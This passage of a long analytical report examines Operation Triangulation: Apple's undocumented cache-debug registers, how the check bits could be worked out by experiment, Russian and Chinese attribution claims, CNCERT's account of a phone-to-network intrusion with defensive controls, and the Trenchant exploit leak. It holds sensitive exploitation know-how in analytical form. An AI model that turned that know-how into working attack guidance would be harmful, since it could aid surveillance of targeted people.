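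The M1 chip in Apple's Macs has the same feature. Larin monitored the relevant addresses for any access while macOS was running and saw none.

### The "hash" that was an error-correcting code

Kaspersky at first took the check value for a hash, a short number calculated from a larger piece of data, and thought Apple had added it to keep outsiders from using the feature. At 20 bits, it would have been weak protection, effective only as long as nobody knew how to calculate it. The check value looked suspicious because it seemed that an insider would have had to reveal the secret calculation protecting this hidden access to memory.

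Hector Martin, a hardware researcher who publishes under the name marcan, recognised the value as an error-correcting code. Kaspersky added this correction to its account on 9 January 2024.

Memory cells occasionally flip from 0 to 1 or back, so hardware stores extra check bits next to the data to catch these errors. For the data bits 1, 0 and 1, for example, a check bit might be 0 to record that the number of ones is even. If the middle bit later flips, the number of ones is odd and no longer matches the check bit. One check bit can reveal an error but not locate it. A Hamming code, the type Martin identified, has several check bits that each cover a different selection of the data, so the combination of failed checks shows which bit flipped. In an example from CHIPS Alliance's *Memory Error Protection*, seven check bits accompany 32 bits of data, enough to correct one wrong bit and detect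 two. Apple's version uses ten check bits for every 256 bits of data.

Hardware normally calculates these bits itself. A feature that requires the user to supply them probably bypasses that calculation and writes directly to the memory cells. Kaspersky concluded that the registers give direct access to a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. An engineer could use such access to test the cache, for instance by storing a deliberate error to see whether the hardware corrects it.

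This explanation also accounts for why Larin, in his experiments, managed to overwrite an instruction in the kernel's own code only once, while further attempts crashed the device. Kaspersky considered this instability, together with the error-correcting code, a sign that the feature changed the cache rather than the main memory.

Test features of this kind are not unusual. A US patent from the same period, *Cache diagnostic techniques* (2021), describes a way to debug a cache in which circuitry puts a cache address in one control register and then reads the data out through another. The correction removes one of the best arguments for a deliberate backdoor, because the supposed secret lock was a normal part of how memory works. It doesn't rule out a backdoor, since a test feature left accessible on purpose would look the same as one that Apple's engineers had forgotten to disable.

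### How the attackers could have learned of the registers

Attackers would have needed to know that the feature existed, where its registers were, how to operate them and how to calculate the check bits. Martin showed that the check-bit calculation was easy to work out. In a Hamming code, each data bit affects the check bits in its own fixed way, so an experimenter can find each data bit's effect separately. With 256 data bits and 1,024 possible check values for each, that takes at most 262,144 attempts. The search would take less than half a minute if each attempt took a ten-thousandth of a second, or about three weeks if every attempt required a seven-second restart.

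marcan (2024) concluded that nobody needed inside access to get the table behind the code, and that the attackers had most likely worked it out by experiment. The demonstration ran on a simulation of the hardware, which reported reliably whether each guess was right. A real chip might give less clear answers, but the number of attempts is small enough that this would hardly stop a well-funded team.

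It is harder to explain how the attackers found the registers. Kaspersky replied that they would still have had to discover the feature, the purpose of every register and the right order to use them in. Martin, quoted by The Stack, had earlier made a similar point. He thought an outsider could guess how the registers worked, but that the attackers had more likely received a hint about where to look. A rough map of which part of the chip uses which addresses would have been enough.

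The attackers could have found the registers by **experiment alone**. The registers are next to known ones, and Apple's published code explains part of the related debugging system. Outsiders have also learned a lot about Apple's chips without documentation. *Reverse Engineering The M1*, a Black Hat slide deck, shows how to explore coprocessors by reading the system's own descriptions of them and recording the messages they exchange. But that method depends on watching software use the hardware, and no known software used these registers, so the attackers would have had to try unknown addresses and learn from the crashes.

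Such experiments are easier on a Mac, whose owner can run low-level software that an iPhone would reject. Macs with Apple's own chips went on sale only in November 2020, more than a year after the oldest traces of infection at Kaspersky. If the attackers were using the registers before those Macs were available, they must have found them on iPhones or learned about them from someone else.

**An earlier software release** may have revealed the feature. Larin had once found something similar in the Blu-ray drives of Sony's PlayStation consoles. Old drive firmware used certain registers to access memory. Sony later stopped using them but left them working, so anyone who had studied the old firmware could still exploit them. Larin doubted that Apple had ever used the feature in software it shipped to customers, because the graphics coprocessor was fairly new, but he thought Apple might have exposed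 it by mistake in one firmware or source code release and then removed it. He had mentioned both this possibility and reverse engineering of the hardware to Ars Technica, according to Daring Fireball's *‘Triangulation’* (2023). A copy of such a release would settle the question, but Larin found nothing in the versions he checked.

The attackers could have learned about the undocumented registers from leaked documents or tools, without Apple's cooperation. Martin strongly suspected that internal Apple debugging tools were circulating in certain circles. An intelligence service could also have stolen documents from Apple or one of its suppliers. Kaspersky did not know whether Apple had designed the feature itself or taken it from another company, so people outside Apple may also have known about it.

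**Help from an insider** could have meant that one employee passed on a document or that the company cooperated. Russia accused Apple of cooperating, which Apple denied. The registers are poor evidence for either, since an attacker with a stolen register map would have written the same exploit as one with a source inside Apple.

It seems most likely that the attackers had a hint about the registers' location and worked out the details by experiment. This would require less luck than a blind search and would not require Apple's cooperation. But nothing in the published exploit shows that there was a hint, or where it might have come from.

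### How Apple blocked the registers

Apple could not remove the registers from phones it had already sold, so it blocked access to them in software. Before a program can use a register, the kernel has to map it by creating a page table entry that points to the register's physical address. The kernel checks a list of address ranges to decide whether to allow certain mappings. In iOS 16.6, Apple added the two ranges that the exploit used.

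Entries on this list normally have a label for the kind of hardware the addresses belong to. Larin had hoped the fix would identify the unknown block, but Apple had given the new entries uninformative labels.

The public notices were no more informative. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 16.6 and iPadOS 16.6* (2023) credits five Kaspersky researchers, says an app might be able to modify "sensitive kernel state" and attributes the fix to "improved state management", but does not mention hardware. For the font flaw, NVD's *CVE-2023-41990*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, refers to "improved handling of caches". According to iTnews, Apple actually removed the ADJUST instruction, silently in iOS 16.3 and six months later in iOS 15, after Kaspersky had reported it. An organisation that uses such notices to decide which updates are urgent could easily have overlooked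 these.

The exploit may have stopped working before the official fixes. In its analysis of the Coruna kit, Kaspersky says Apple patched the kernel exploit in the fourth beta of iOS 16.5, after Kaspersky reported it, although Apple's notices date the fixes to iOS 16.5.1 and 16.6.

The new entries blocked access to these registers, but the graphics coprocessor remained useful to attackers. littlelailo's *Deep dive and technical analysis of the Coruna exploit framework* lists CVE-2023-38606 as one of five ways past the Page Protection Layer in that kit. It shows that another of the five, which worked on iOS 17.1, also used the graphics coprocessor to change a page table. That exploit could also defeat the Secure Page Table Monitor, which replaced the Page Protection Layer on A15 and later chips and runs with higher privileges than the kernel. Apple has since fixed that flaw too.

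The Page Protection Layer forced the attackers to find and maintain one more exploit, which they lost when Kaspersky reported it to Apple. Larin and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that advanced hardware protections are "useless" against a sophisticated attacker as long as other hardware features can bypass them. But a phone's owner can do nothing about a hardware feature like this one. An employee with an A16 iPhone, the newest model at the time, and every update Apple had released by the end of 2022 would still have been vulnerable to this chain.

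## Russia's accusation against Apple and the NSA, and its iPhone bans

On 1 June 2023, the same day as Kaspersky's announcement, the FSB said it had uncovered an American intelligence operation that used previously unknown malware on iPhones. It said the malware used "software vulnerabilities provided by the manufacturer", as translated in CyberScoop's *Russian government accuses Apple of colluding with NSA in iPhone spy operation*. The FSB also said the case showed Apple's "close cooperation" with US intelligence, in particular the National Security Agency (NSA).

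The FSB said the malware had infected several thousand phones. It said some belonged to Russian subscribers, while others used foreign numbers or SIM cards registered to embassies and diplomatic missions in Russia, including those of NATO members, former Soviet states, Israel, Syria and China. The Record's *Russia accuses US of hacking thousands of Apple devices* describes this as spying on Russian diplomats, but the missions the FSB listed are foreign.

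Apple replied that it had "never worked with any government to insert a backdoor into any Apple product" and never would. A backdoor is a way in that the maker builds deliberately, so the denial does not cover other help, such as sharing technical documents. According to Turton and Rudnitsky's *U.S. intelligence hacked thousands of iPhones belonging to Russians and diplomats* (2023), Apple's spokesperson did not comment on whether anyone had hacked Russian iPhones. Apple pointed out that Kaspersky had reported no successful attack on any version newer than iOS 15.7. SecurityWeek's *Apple Denies Helping US Government Hack Russian iPhones* said this suggested that the attackers had used no zero-days, but they had.

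The FSB claimed that it had found the same campaign as Kaspersky, that the NSA was behind it, and that Apple had helped. The NSA declined to comment, and Kaspersky named no attacker.

### Did the FSB and Kaspersky find the same campaign?

The FSB published no malware sample, server names or data from an infected phone, so outsiders cannot compare its findings with Kaspersky's. The link between the two cases comes from an alert that Russia's national computer-incident centre issued the same day. A Kaspersky spokeswoman first told The Record that the company could not verify a connection. An hour later, she said the Russian agency had publicly stated that the indicators of compromise (traces that reveal an infection, such as the names of the attackers' servers) were the same in both cases. Ivan Kwiatkowski, a senior researcher at Kaspersky, also wrote that the two sets of activities were "in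 fact related".

The matching indicators are weaker evidence than they seem, because the centre may have taken them from Kaspersky's report, which the alert cited, according to CyberScoop. They would be independent evidence only if the Russian authorities had compiled their own list before seeing Kaspersky's, and nobody has published such a list.

The two announcements still probably described the same campaign. Both appeared on the same day and reported unknown malware that attacked only iPhones, and a researcher at the company that held the evidence thought they were connected.

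The mention of SIM cards suggests that the FSB may have counted phones from mobile operators' records. It is unlikely to have examined the phones of Chinese or NATO diplomats, but if it knew the names of the attackers' servers, it could have searched the records for every subscriber whose phone had contacted them. The FSB can monitor Russian networks through an interception system called SORM, which a journalist quoted in Meduza's *FSB says foreign intelligence agencies planted ‘spyware’ on Russian officials’ phones* (2026) names as one way to overhear an official's calls. If the FSB counted phones this way, its total may be too high, because some phones could have contacted a server, failed the validators' checks and never received the spyware. Nobody outside the Russian government has confirmed the figure of several thousand.

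### Was it the NSA?

As Turton and Rudnitsky point out, the FSB did not say which US agency had carried out the attacks. It mentioned the NSA as Apple's partner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Russian iPhone users* (2023), an entry in the think tank's database of cyberattacks, omits this distinction. It lists the United States as the suspected sponsor and says that Russian security services attributed the attack to the NSA. It gives no other evidence, so it does not independently support the FSB's claim.

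The targets and sophistication of the attack are consistent with a US operation. Diplomats in Moscow are an obvious target for US intelligence, and so is a company that investigates US hacking tools. Zack Ganot, head of the Israeli company Sunday Security, told Bloomberg that the sophistication left only a handful of possible attackers, but these would include some US allies. According to SecurityWeek, Israeli intelligence is the suspected author of Duqu 2.0, the spyware Kaspersky found on its network in 2015. The presence of Israeli missions on the FSB's list doesn't clear Israel any more than the presence of NATO missions clears the United States, since intelligence services also spy on friendly countries.

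The most detailed case against the United States comes from Antiy, a Chinese security company. Its *Airborne Delivery and Covert Penetration*, based on a talk from September 2025, compares Triangulation with an older iPhone implant that the company captured in 2014. The older implant contained the identifier "ace02468bdf13579", which also appears in NSA tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers later leaked. This is strong evidence that the older implant came from the NSA, because two unrelated developers are very unlikely to choose the same identifier.

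Antiy reports no such match for Triangulation and bases its case on similar methods. NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe a program called Validator, which checks a target before the agency sends more valuable spyware, and the Triangulation attackers also used validators. Antiy adds that both used server names made of random words, strong encryption, and separate modules for separate tasks. However, anyone with zero-days worth millions of dollars has good reason to check a target first, and other services could have read the same leaked documents. Antiy acknowledges it could confirm only tactical and technical similarities. It also ran TriangleDB against a simulated command server and reproduced its audio recording, but this only confirms how the implant works.

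Antiy has an interest in the matter. It says it was named at a US congressional hearing in 2022 for analysing NSA and CIA operations, and that sanctions against companies like it were discussed there. It also writes that Kaspersky's first report exposed US intelligence agencies, although Kaspersky accused nobody in that report. In 2025, the Chinese government accused the NSA of attacking staff phones at a Chinese institution.

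A comment signed by the antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev under Schneier's blog post *Operation Triangulation* (2023) argued that the FSB was politically motivated and had given no technical evidence. The comment added, without giving reasons, that even if the NSA was responsible, it was not the unit known as the Equation Group, which Antiy blames.

The exploits cannot settle the question either, because they can change hands. Google found the Coruna kit, which reuses the kernel exploit, on many fake Chinese financial websites.

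The FSB had a motive to accuse the United States. A month earlier, the US Justice Department had announced that it had disrupted Snake, spyware that it said an FSB unit had used for more than twenty years. Oleg Shakirov, a Russian cyber policy expert, told CyberScoop that the FSB was under no real pressure to show the public more evidence. He calls such accusations "quasi-attribution" because they are fairly specific but lack technical detail.

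Kaspersky's refusal to name an attacker is harder to interpret, because the company had reasons to stay silent whatever it believed. It has reason to resent Washington, which banned its software from federal systems in 2017, but it also sells worldwide and insists that it is independent of the Russian state. Repeating the FSB's accusation would have undermined that claim, and contradicting the FSB would have been risky for a company based in Moscow.

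The United States is the most plausible suspect, given the targets and how few states have this capability. But neither Russia nor China has published anything that connects a US agency to the attackers' servers, accounts or code.

### Did Apple help?

The FSB gave no evidence for this claim. The most common argument for it relies on the undocumented hardware registers, which became public only in December 2023, almost seven months after the accusation.

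The attackers could have learned of the registers without the company's help, through experiments, a leak or a single employee, which makes the registers weaker evidence that Apple colluded. Suppose someone initially put the chance that Apple cooperated at 5%, and thought an exploit like this was twice as likely if it had. Learning about the registers should raise that estimate only to about 10%.

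Other parts of the attack suggest that Apple did not cooperate. Apple controls code signing for iPhones, so it might have signed the attackers' spyware if it had been helping them. Instead, they had to build their first stage from fragments of Apple's existing code, infect phones again after every restart, and try to block the updates that would have fixed the flaws they used to get in.

Apple could still have helped in secret by leaving flaws open for the attackers to exploit. Both sides would have wanted this to look exactly like an attack without Apple's help, so secret help is impossible to rule out, but the exploit chain is not evidence for it.

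Apple's response does not settle whether it helped the NSA. Sophos' *Apple patch fixes zero-day kernel hole reported by Kaspersky* shows that Apple credited three Kaspersky researchers by name when it fixed the kernel flaw, three weeks after the accusation. Once the flaw had been reported, a company would do this whether or not it had helped the NSA. Better evidence would be an internal document, testimony from someone involved, or proof that the attackers' knowledge of the registers came from Apple with its approval, but none of this is public.

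### The restrictions from 2023 to 2026

Russia began restricting iPhones before either announcement. In March 2023, the newspaper Kommersant reported that Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy head of the presidential administration, had told staff who worked on domestic politics to get rid of their iPhones by 1 April. One source said they could throw the phones away or give them to their children. The Kremlin recommended Android phones, Chinese alternatives or devices with the Russian operating system Aurora, according to The Insider's *Kremlin staff banned from using iPhones, Kommersant reports*. Reuters' *Kremlin tells officials to stop using iPhones* (2023) adds that these staff were preparing for the 2024 presidential election.

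Kaspersky had noticed the suspicious traffic by then, but no public evidence shows that its investigation prompted the order. Russia may also have wanted to make its mobile phones independent of Western technology. Kommersant described the ban as part of such an effort, according to The Asia Business Daily's *iPhone, Throw It Away or Give It to Your Children*.

The order had a limited effect. On 1 June, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said up to 30% of the presidential administration's employees still used iPhones for personal communication, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Officials Continue to Use iPhones Despite US Espionage Fears* (2023). TASS's *Peskov knows nothing about malware-infected iPhones in use among Kremlin staff* reported that, when asked, he said he knew of no infections among Kremlin staff.

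The restrictions spread after the FSB's statement:

- In June 2023, the government barred officials from bringing iPhones into cabinet meetings, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Govt Officials Banned From Bringing iPhones Into Cabinet Meetings* (2023).
- In July, the trade ministry banned iPhones for "work purposes". The state defence group Rostec had introduced a similar ban or was about to, according to NDTV's *Russia Bans iPhones For Government Officials Over Spying Fears*.
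- In August, the digital ministry set out its own rules. Staff without a suitable Android phone had to open work email and documents on a computer, and the ministry would not buy them phones, according to Interfax (2023).
- The transport ministry, the tax service and Russian Railways also restricted Apple devices that summer. The central bank and the emergencies ministry followed later in the year.

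Peskov, however, kept using an iPhone. In an interview that TASS reported, the spokesman called it "a great invention" but warned that its operating system raised security concerns for Russians.

Little public information exists on how strictly these bodies applied their rules in 2025, and none of them appears to have announced an end to the rules. In June 2026, Anatoly Wasserman, a member of the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, called iPhones a threat to civil servants and described moving his own aides to Android, according to Миронова (2026), in *Вассерман пересадил помощниц с iPhone на Android*. That he made this decision himself suggests there was no general ban.

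The government has not extended the restrictions to the public. In July 2026 the digital ministry said it did not plan to disable iPhones in Russia, as Life.ru's *Слухи об отключении iPhone развеяны* (2026) reported. That month, the government ordered civil servants to move all work chats to Russian messaging apps by 2030, according to Калинина's *Российских госслужащих обязали перейти в отечественные мессенджеры* (2026).

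Russia had accused Apple of working with American intelligence. By November 2026, it was demanding that Apple give Russian security agencies access to users' communications and threatening restrictions if the company refused, according to *Russia tightens control over foreign technology* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### What a ban on one brand achieves

If Apple were secretly helping the NSA, it would make sense for Russia to ban iPhones, because no setting or update could make a phone safe from its own manufacturer. But avoiding Apple for this reason means trusting another manufacturer, and possibly another government. In February 2026, after tests by the German government, NATO approved iPhones and iPads for information classified as NATO Restricted, its lowest classification level, as Apple's *iPhone and iPad approved to handle classified NATO information* (2026) announced. NATO and Russia can reach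 opposite conclusions about the same phone because they fear different intelligence services.

If the attackers simply found flaws in Apple's software, the ban achieves much less. It would have stopped Triangulation, which needed iMessage, and it forces an attacker with only an iPhone chain to obtain an Android one. But zero-click chains for the two systems sell for similar prices, so an intelligence service that can afford one can probably afford the other. The digital ministry's refusal to buy phones may have made some employees easier to attack, if they switched to cheap or old Android models that no longer received updates.

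A ban on work use also lets employees keep carrying their iPhones. TriangleDB could record through the microphone whether or not the phone held any work documents. Keeping phones out of meetings prevents such recording there, but only if the rule covers every brand. Peskov had similarly said in March 2023 that no smartphone should be used for official business because all of them, Android and iOS alike, were fairly "transparent", according to iClarified.

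Three years after the first restrictions, the FSB said that foreign spies had infected the phones of senior Russian officials. It did not explain how, name the spyware, provide evidence or link the case to Triangulation, according to The Record's *Russia claims foreign spy agencies hacked officials' phones*. This time its advice covered all mobile phones, not only iPhones. Meduza reports that the FSB called it "unacceptable" to discuss confidential information on or near them.

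## China's account of a phone attack that led into an internal network

On 19 October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an. The ministry said the attackers had first hacked employees' phones, then used login credentials from them to enter the centre's computers. The centre generates and broadcasts Beijing Time, which China's power grid, banks and phone networks rely on. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* compares the centre to the US Naval Observatory.

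Kaspersky reported only that its attackers had reached data on phones. In the Chinese account, attackers moved from an employee's phone into the employer's network. This claim is much harder to check, but it is important for any organisation deciding how far to trust its staff's phones.

CNCERT, China's national computer-emergency centre, gave the most detailed account in a technical report published the same day. It named the operation against the phones as "Triangulation". Fortune (2025) reported that the ministry's own post blamed a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service without naming the brand. Kaspersky found Triangulation only on iPhones, so CNCERT in effect identified the brand as Apple.

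### From the administrator's phone to the authentication server

According to CNCERT, the attackers spied on the phones of more than ten employees between 24 March 2022 and 11 April 2023, taking contacts, text messages, photos and locations. One of the phones belonged to a network administrator. In September 2022, the attackers used this phone to obtain login credentials that let them control an office computer remotely.

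Between 11 April and 3 August 2023, the attackers logged in to the computer more than 80 times, often in the small hours, and used it to explore the internal network. They connected through an anonymising network. CNCERT mentions no malicious program on the computer during these months. The attackers may not have needed one, since a valid login let them use the computer as its owner would.

On 3 August, the attackers began installing a program that CNCERT calls Back_eleven on the "network-management computer". The Chinese term could mean the administrator's office computer or a separate machine for running the network. If it was the office computer, the login from the phone gave the attackers direct access to a machine that controlled the whole network. This early version was crude, and the attackers had to switch off the antivirus software before each use. They erased their traces afterwards.

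In March and April 2024 the attackers replaced it with a better set of tools. eHome_0cx stayed on the computer, started along with ordinary Windows services and loaded the other programs. An improved Back_eleven carried the attackers' traffic through an encrypted tunnel. New_Dsz_Implant stole data, using 25 modules for different tasks. Each program encrypted its data twice, and together they applied four layers of encryption. CNCERT says the attackers looked for the reason whenever a file changed or the computer restarted.

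News reports repeated the ministry's figure of 42 "special cyberattack weapons". CNCERT's count includes the three main programs, their modules and other malicious files, so the attackers did not have 42 separate hacking tools.

In May and June 2024, the attackers went from the network-management computer to a firewall and to the server that checks logins for internet access. They stole data from that server, which may have helped them get into other accounts. The ministry says they also tried to enter the centre's new ground-based timing system and plant tools that could disable it. The Record describes the system as essentially a backup for satellite navigation. CNCERT repeats the claim of an attempted attack, but the evidence in its four-stage account concerns only spying.

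### What the attackers could have taken from the phone

CNCERT does not say what kind of credential the attackers took. Malagis, a Chinese blogger, noticed this gap and guessed that the phone had received the computer's password. The possibilities below are also analysis, not part of CNCERT's report.

The simplest route from the phone into the network is a **saved password**. Network administrators often fix problems when they are away from the office, so this one may have had a remote-control app on the phone, with its password stored in the keychain. TriangleDB could copy the keychain. According to MITRE's *Credentials from Password Stores*, which describes the Mac version, some keychain entries also sync between devices through iCloud, so an employee's phone may hold a password that the employee typed only on another device. The attackers can then enter the stolen password on their own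 computer.

The phone might also have held a certificate and its private key, the secret that proves the certificate's owner is genuine. Some companies' remote-access systems accept these in place of a password. Kaspersky says an iPhone's keychain may contain certificates and digital identities. An attacker who controls the phone can copy a private key if the phone stores it as ordinary data. If a chip holds the key and never releases it, the attacker can use the key only through the phone, while the implant is running.

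The administrator may simply have photographed the password or sent it in a message. CNCERT lists photos and text messages among the stolen data.

A session token or a one-time code is less likely. Tokens mostly give access to websites and apps and usually expire, while a one-time code typically works for only about a minute. CNCERT dates the theft to September 2022 and the first series of logins to April 2023, which suggests that the secret stayed valid for seven months. But the attackers were still spying on the phones during that time, so they could have taken a newer copy.

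According to CNCERT's dates, the phone attacks ended on the day the logins began. From then on, the attackers could not have read a new code on the administrator's phone for each login. So either the computer did not require a second proof of identity, or the attackers had also copied the secret that an app uses to generate such codes.

CNCERT describes the theft of one employee's credentials. Li Jianhua, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told the state broadcaster that the attackers had gained the legitimate access rights of several employees (Li, Wang and Yang, 2025, *先后启用42款特种武器 “北京时间”遭美国网攻更多细节曝光*). Neither account explains the difference.

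### Which controls would have stopped them

CNCERT's report does not review the centre's defences. For each stage of CNCERT's account, the table lists measures that could have stopped or exposed the attackers. The choice of measures is again this report's analysis.

| Stage in CNCERT's account | What could have stopped or exposed it |
|---|---|
| Infection of the phones, from March 2022 | Little that an employer controls, because the Triangulation exploits were zero-days |
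| Theft of the computer login, September 2022 | Keeping work passwords and keys off phones |
| Remote logins, from April 2023 | A hardware security key; access only from registered computers; alerts for night-time logins |
| Installation of Back_eleven, from August 2023 | Antivirus software that a remote user cannot switch off, and an alert whenever it stops |
| Attack on the firewall and authentication server, from May 2024 | Accepting administrators' commands only from a dedicated computer that has no connection to the internet or the office network |

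A hardware security key is a separate physical device that proves a user's identity at login without releasing its secret. The attackers could have copied everything on the administrator's phone and still lacked the key. The key protects the computer only if every way of logging in requires it. Many remote-control programs accept a password alone, and installing one of these bypasses the protection.

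The login stage was also the best chance to catch the attackers. Someone used a network administrator's account dozens of times, through an anonymising network and often in the middle of the night. Each of these should have prompted a call to the administrator.

Even after the attackers stole the password, the centre could have shut them out in June 2023 by scanning its employees' phones and replacing every password and key on the infected ones. Kaspersky released its warning and scanning program early that month. By CNCERT's dates, the attackers were still logging in two months later and had not yet installed any of their programs. Resetting or replacing the phones would not have been enough, because the attackers no longer needed them to log in.

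It is unclear when the centre learned of the attack. CyberScoop's *China’s spy agency accuses NSA of yearslong attack* notes that the ministry did not say when it discovered the attack or removed the intruders. The state broadcaster reported that state security noticed the intrusion from the beginning and repeatedly cut the attackers off. If so, state security knowingly left them inside an important national institute for more than two years. Investigators sometimes watch an intruder to gather evidence, but it is at least as likely that the ministry was exaggerating its vigilance.

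### How much of this outsiders can check

The ministry is an intelligence agency accusing a rival, and CNCERT is part of the same state, so neither account independently confirms the other.

The two accounts also disagree on dates. The ministry says the phone attacks began on 25 March 2022 and the stolen credentials were first used on 18 April 2023, according to *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025). CNCERT's dates are a day and a week earlier, respectively. The ministry says the attacks on internal systems ended in June 2024, but CNCERT lists another theft on 13 July. These differences could be errors in summarising a long investigation and don't show that either account is false.

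CNCERT published technical evidence about the computers, including records of the antivirus software being switched off, descriptions of the programs, and the internet addresses of some of the attackers' servers from August 2023 to May 2024. It published no comparable evidence about the phones, such as a malicious message, traces from a backup, or a record of a phone contacting any of the servers Kaspersky had named. CNCERT could well have had such evidence, since Kaspersky's program can find old infections in backups, but outsiders cannot verify from what it published that the attack on the phones was Triangulation.

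The link between the phone and the computer is even harder to prove, because the attackers could have got the same password through a fake login page or from spyware on the administrator's home computer. Without a record of the password leaving the phone, investigators would have had to infer the link from the order of events. They may have had good reasons to do so, but CNCERT doesn't report any.

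CNCERT's evidence for blaming the NSA is that New_Dsz_Implant closely resembles DanderSpritz, an NSA platform for controlling hacked computers, in its structure and detailed code. The newer program hides more of its function names, disguises its modules as normal Windows components and imitates a user's clicks to fool antivirus software. Its modules contain build dates from 2016 to 2018, while those in the DanderSpritz modules are from 2012 and 2013.

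This is better evidence than similar tactics, but other people have had access to NSA code. Antiy's *Analysis of the Equation Group’s EQUATION DRUG Platform* found parts of DanderSpritz among 61 files that the Shadow Brokers released in January 2017. Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, found strong evidence that APT31, a Chinese hacking group, had obtained the files of other NSA exploits. Modules built before the leak would point more clearly to the NSA than later ones, but CNCERT's range of build dates includes both periods, and developers can falsify these dates. CNCERT also notes that eHome_0cx starts itself from the same place in the Windows settings as older NSA tools, but many unrelated attackers use that place too.

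If CNCERT is right about both the phones and the code, the case would connect Triangulation to NSA code, which Antiy's comparison of the campaign with older NSA operations did not do. But that connection depends on the stolen password, and CNCERT offers less evidence for that step than for any other.

The timing of the attacks adds little to the evidence that the NSA was responsible. CGTN's *China reports seizing solid evidence of US NSA cyber intrusion* (2025) reports that most took place between midnight and dawn in Beijing. In summer that is the afternoon and early evening at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, but attackers from any country might prefer to work when their target's office is empty. The two thefts for which CNCERT gives an hour both took place at nine in the morning.

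### The response from the NSA and from researchers

The NSA told reporters that it "does not confirm nor deny allegations in the media regarding its operations", an answer it would probably have given whether or not the accusation was true. China has kept using the case. Feng (2026) reports in *China rejects US cyber smear* that a foreign ministry spokesperson cited it in August 2026 while rejecting American accusations of Chinese hacking, and said the United States had never responded.

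The Record reported that neither China's allies nor private security companies had backed the ministry's claim. It described the accusation as one of a series that Western commentators see as attempts to deflect criticism of China's own hacking. Two months earlier, agencies from more than a dozen countries had blamed three Chinese companies for spying on infrastructure around the world. The Record first said that China had provided no evidence, but corrected its article because CNCERT had published its analysis.

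Researchers were already sceptical of such accusations. SentinelOne, an American security company, had reviewed earlier Chinese claims of US hacking and found that they recycled leaked American documents or offered no technical evidence, which it thought was probably because of China's secrecy laws. *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense* (2025), a review by the Australian investigator inversecos, collected the methods that Chinese organisations attribute to the NSA and warned that the allegations were unverified. CNCERT's report on the time centre is more specific than the claims SentinelOne criticised, but it omits the evidence that matters most to an employer.

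The Grugq and Uren (2025), two independent commentators, devoted an episode of the security podcast *Between Two Nerds* to the substance of the report, titled "NSA gets its mojo back!" The Chinese security company 360 told Feng that it had detected attacks by North American groups on national timekeeping in 2025. This statement does little to confirm the case, because 2025 is after the events CNCERT describes and 360 has helped with other Chinese investigations of the NSA.

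The accusation is plausible in one respect, because the time centre's work has military uses and would obviously interest an American intelligence agency. The Record points out that spying on such a target would not necessarily break the norms for cyberspace agreed at the United Nations.

### What the case supports if it is true, and if it is not

If CNCERT's account is accurate, the attackers needed only one phone out of more than ten to get into the internal network, because its owner was a network administrator. They were still inside the network more than a year after they stopped attacking the phones. An employer in this position would have to assume that every password and key stored on an infected phone had leaked, and also search its computers for intruders.

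If the phone stage is invented or mistaken, no public case shows Triangulation's operators moving from a phone into an employer's network. The danger would remain, because TriangleDB could copy stored passwords. But organisations would have no example for judging how often attackers use such passwords or how far they get.

The intrusion may also have been real, but with a password that came from somewhere other than the phone. A hardware security key and a restriction to registered computers would still have blocked the logins, since both work no matter how the password leaked.

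## The exploit maker Trenchant and the spread of the Triangulation exploits

In 2025, Apple warned a developer of iPhone exploits that someone had targeted his iPhone with government spyware, TechCrunch reported later that year. He had worked at Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that builds hacking tools for Western intelligence agencies. Trenchant had suspected him of leaking its exploits and fired him. The manager who suspended him, Peter Williams, later confessed to selling the company's exploits to a Russian broker.

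Trenchant may also be connected to Operation Triangulation. In March 2026, Google disclosed Coruna, a kit of iPhone exploits that criminals were using to steal cryptocurrency. The kit contains an updated version of the Triangulation kernel exploit, and two former L3Harris employees say that Trenchant built at least part of the kit.

### The developer whom Apple warned

L3Harris bought two Australian firms, Azimuth and Linchpin Labs, in 2018 and formed Trenchant from them, according to Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. In October 2024, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had obtained some of its tools, and it began looking for the source of the leak.

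In February 2025, Trenchant called the developer to its London office for what he thought was a team-building exercise. There he had to join a video call with Williams, the general manager. Williams said the company suspected the developer of secretly working for someone else and was suspending him. Trenchant took his devices and later fired him. The developer told TechCrunch that Williams never gave him a reason. He heard from a colleague that the company thought he had stolen and leaked zero-days for the Chrome browser, which he denies. SecurityWeek notes that he worked on iOS exploits.

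Apple's warning was a threat notification, a message telling a user that they were probably targeted by advanced spyware. It does not prove that the attack succeeded. No public evidence shows who targeted the developer, which spyware they used, or whether they got into his phone.

A foreign intelligence service would have had an obvious motive, because an exploit developer's phone might reveal unpublished flaws or the names of colleagues and customers. A Western agency investigating the leak might have wanted to read a suspect's messages. No public evidence supports either explanation, and the second would mean the developer was targeted on a false suspicion.

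### The manager who sold the exploits

Williams worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the NSA, before joining one of the firms that became Trenchant. Bloomberg's *Hacking Lab Boss Charged with Seeking to Sell Secrets*, by O'Neill and Strohm (2025), reported that prosecutors first accused him of taking seven trade secrets from two companies. On 29 October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets, each carrying up to ten years in prison. He admitted stealing at least eight exploit components over three years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The department does not name his employer, but Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) names Trenchant.

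The court documents that Zetter describes show how the trade worked. In April 2022, Williams opened an email account under the name "John Taylor" and contacted Operation Zero, the Russian broker that advertises for non-NATO customers. Each tool had its own contract, the first worth about $240,000. The broker generally paid once it had confirmed that the exploit worked, then paid more if it kept working. In one case, Williams promised at least three months of support for $10,000 a month. A December 2023 contract was for $2 million, in line with a price that the broker had advertised that September.

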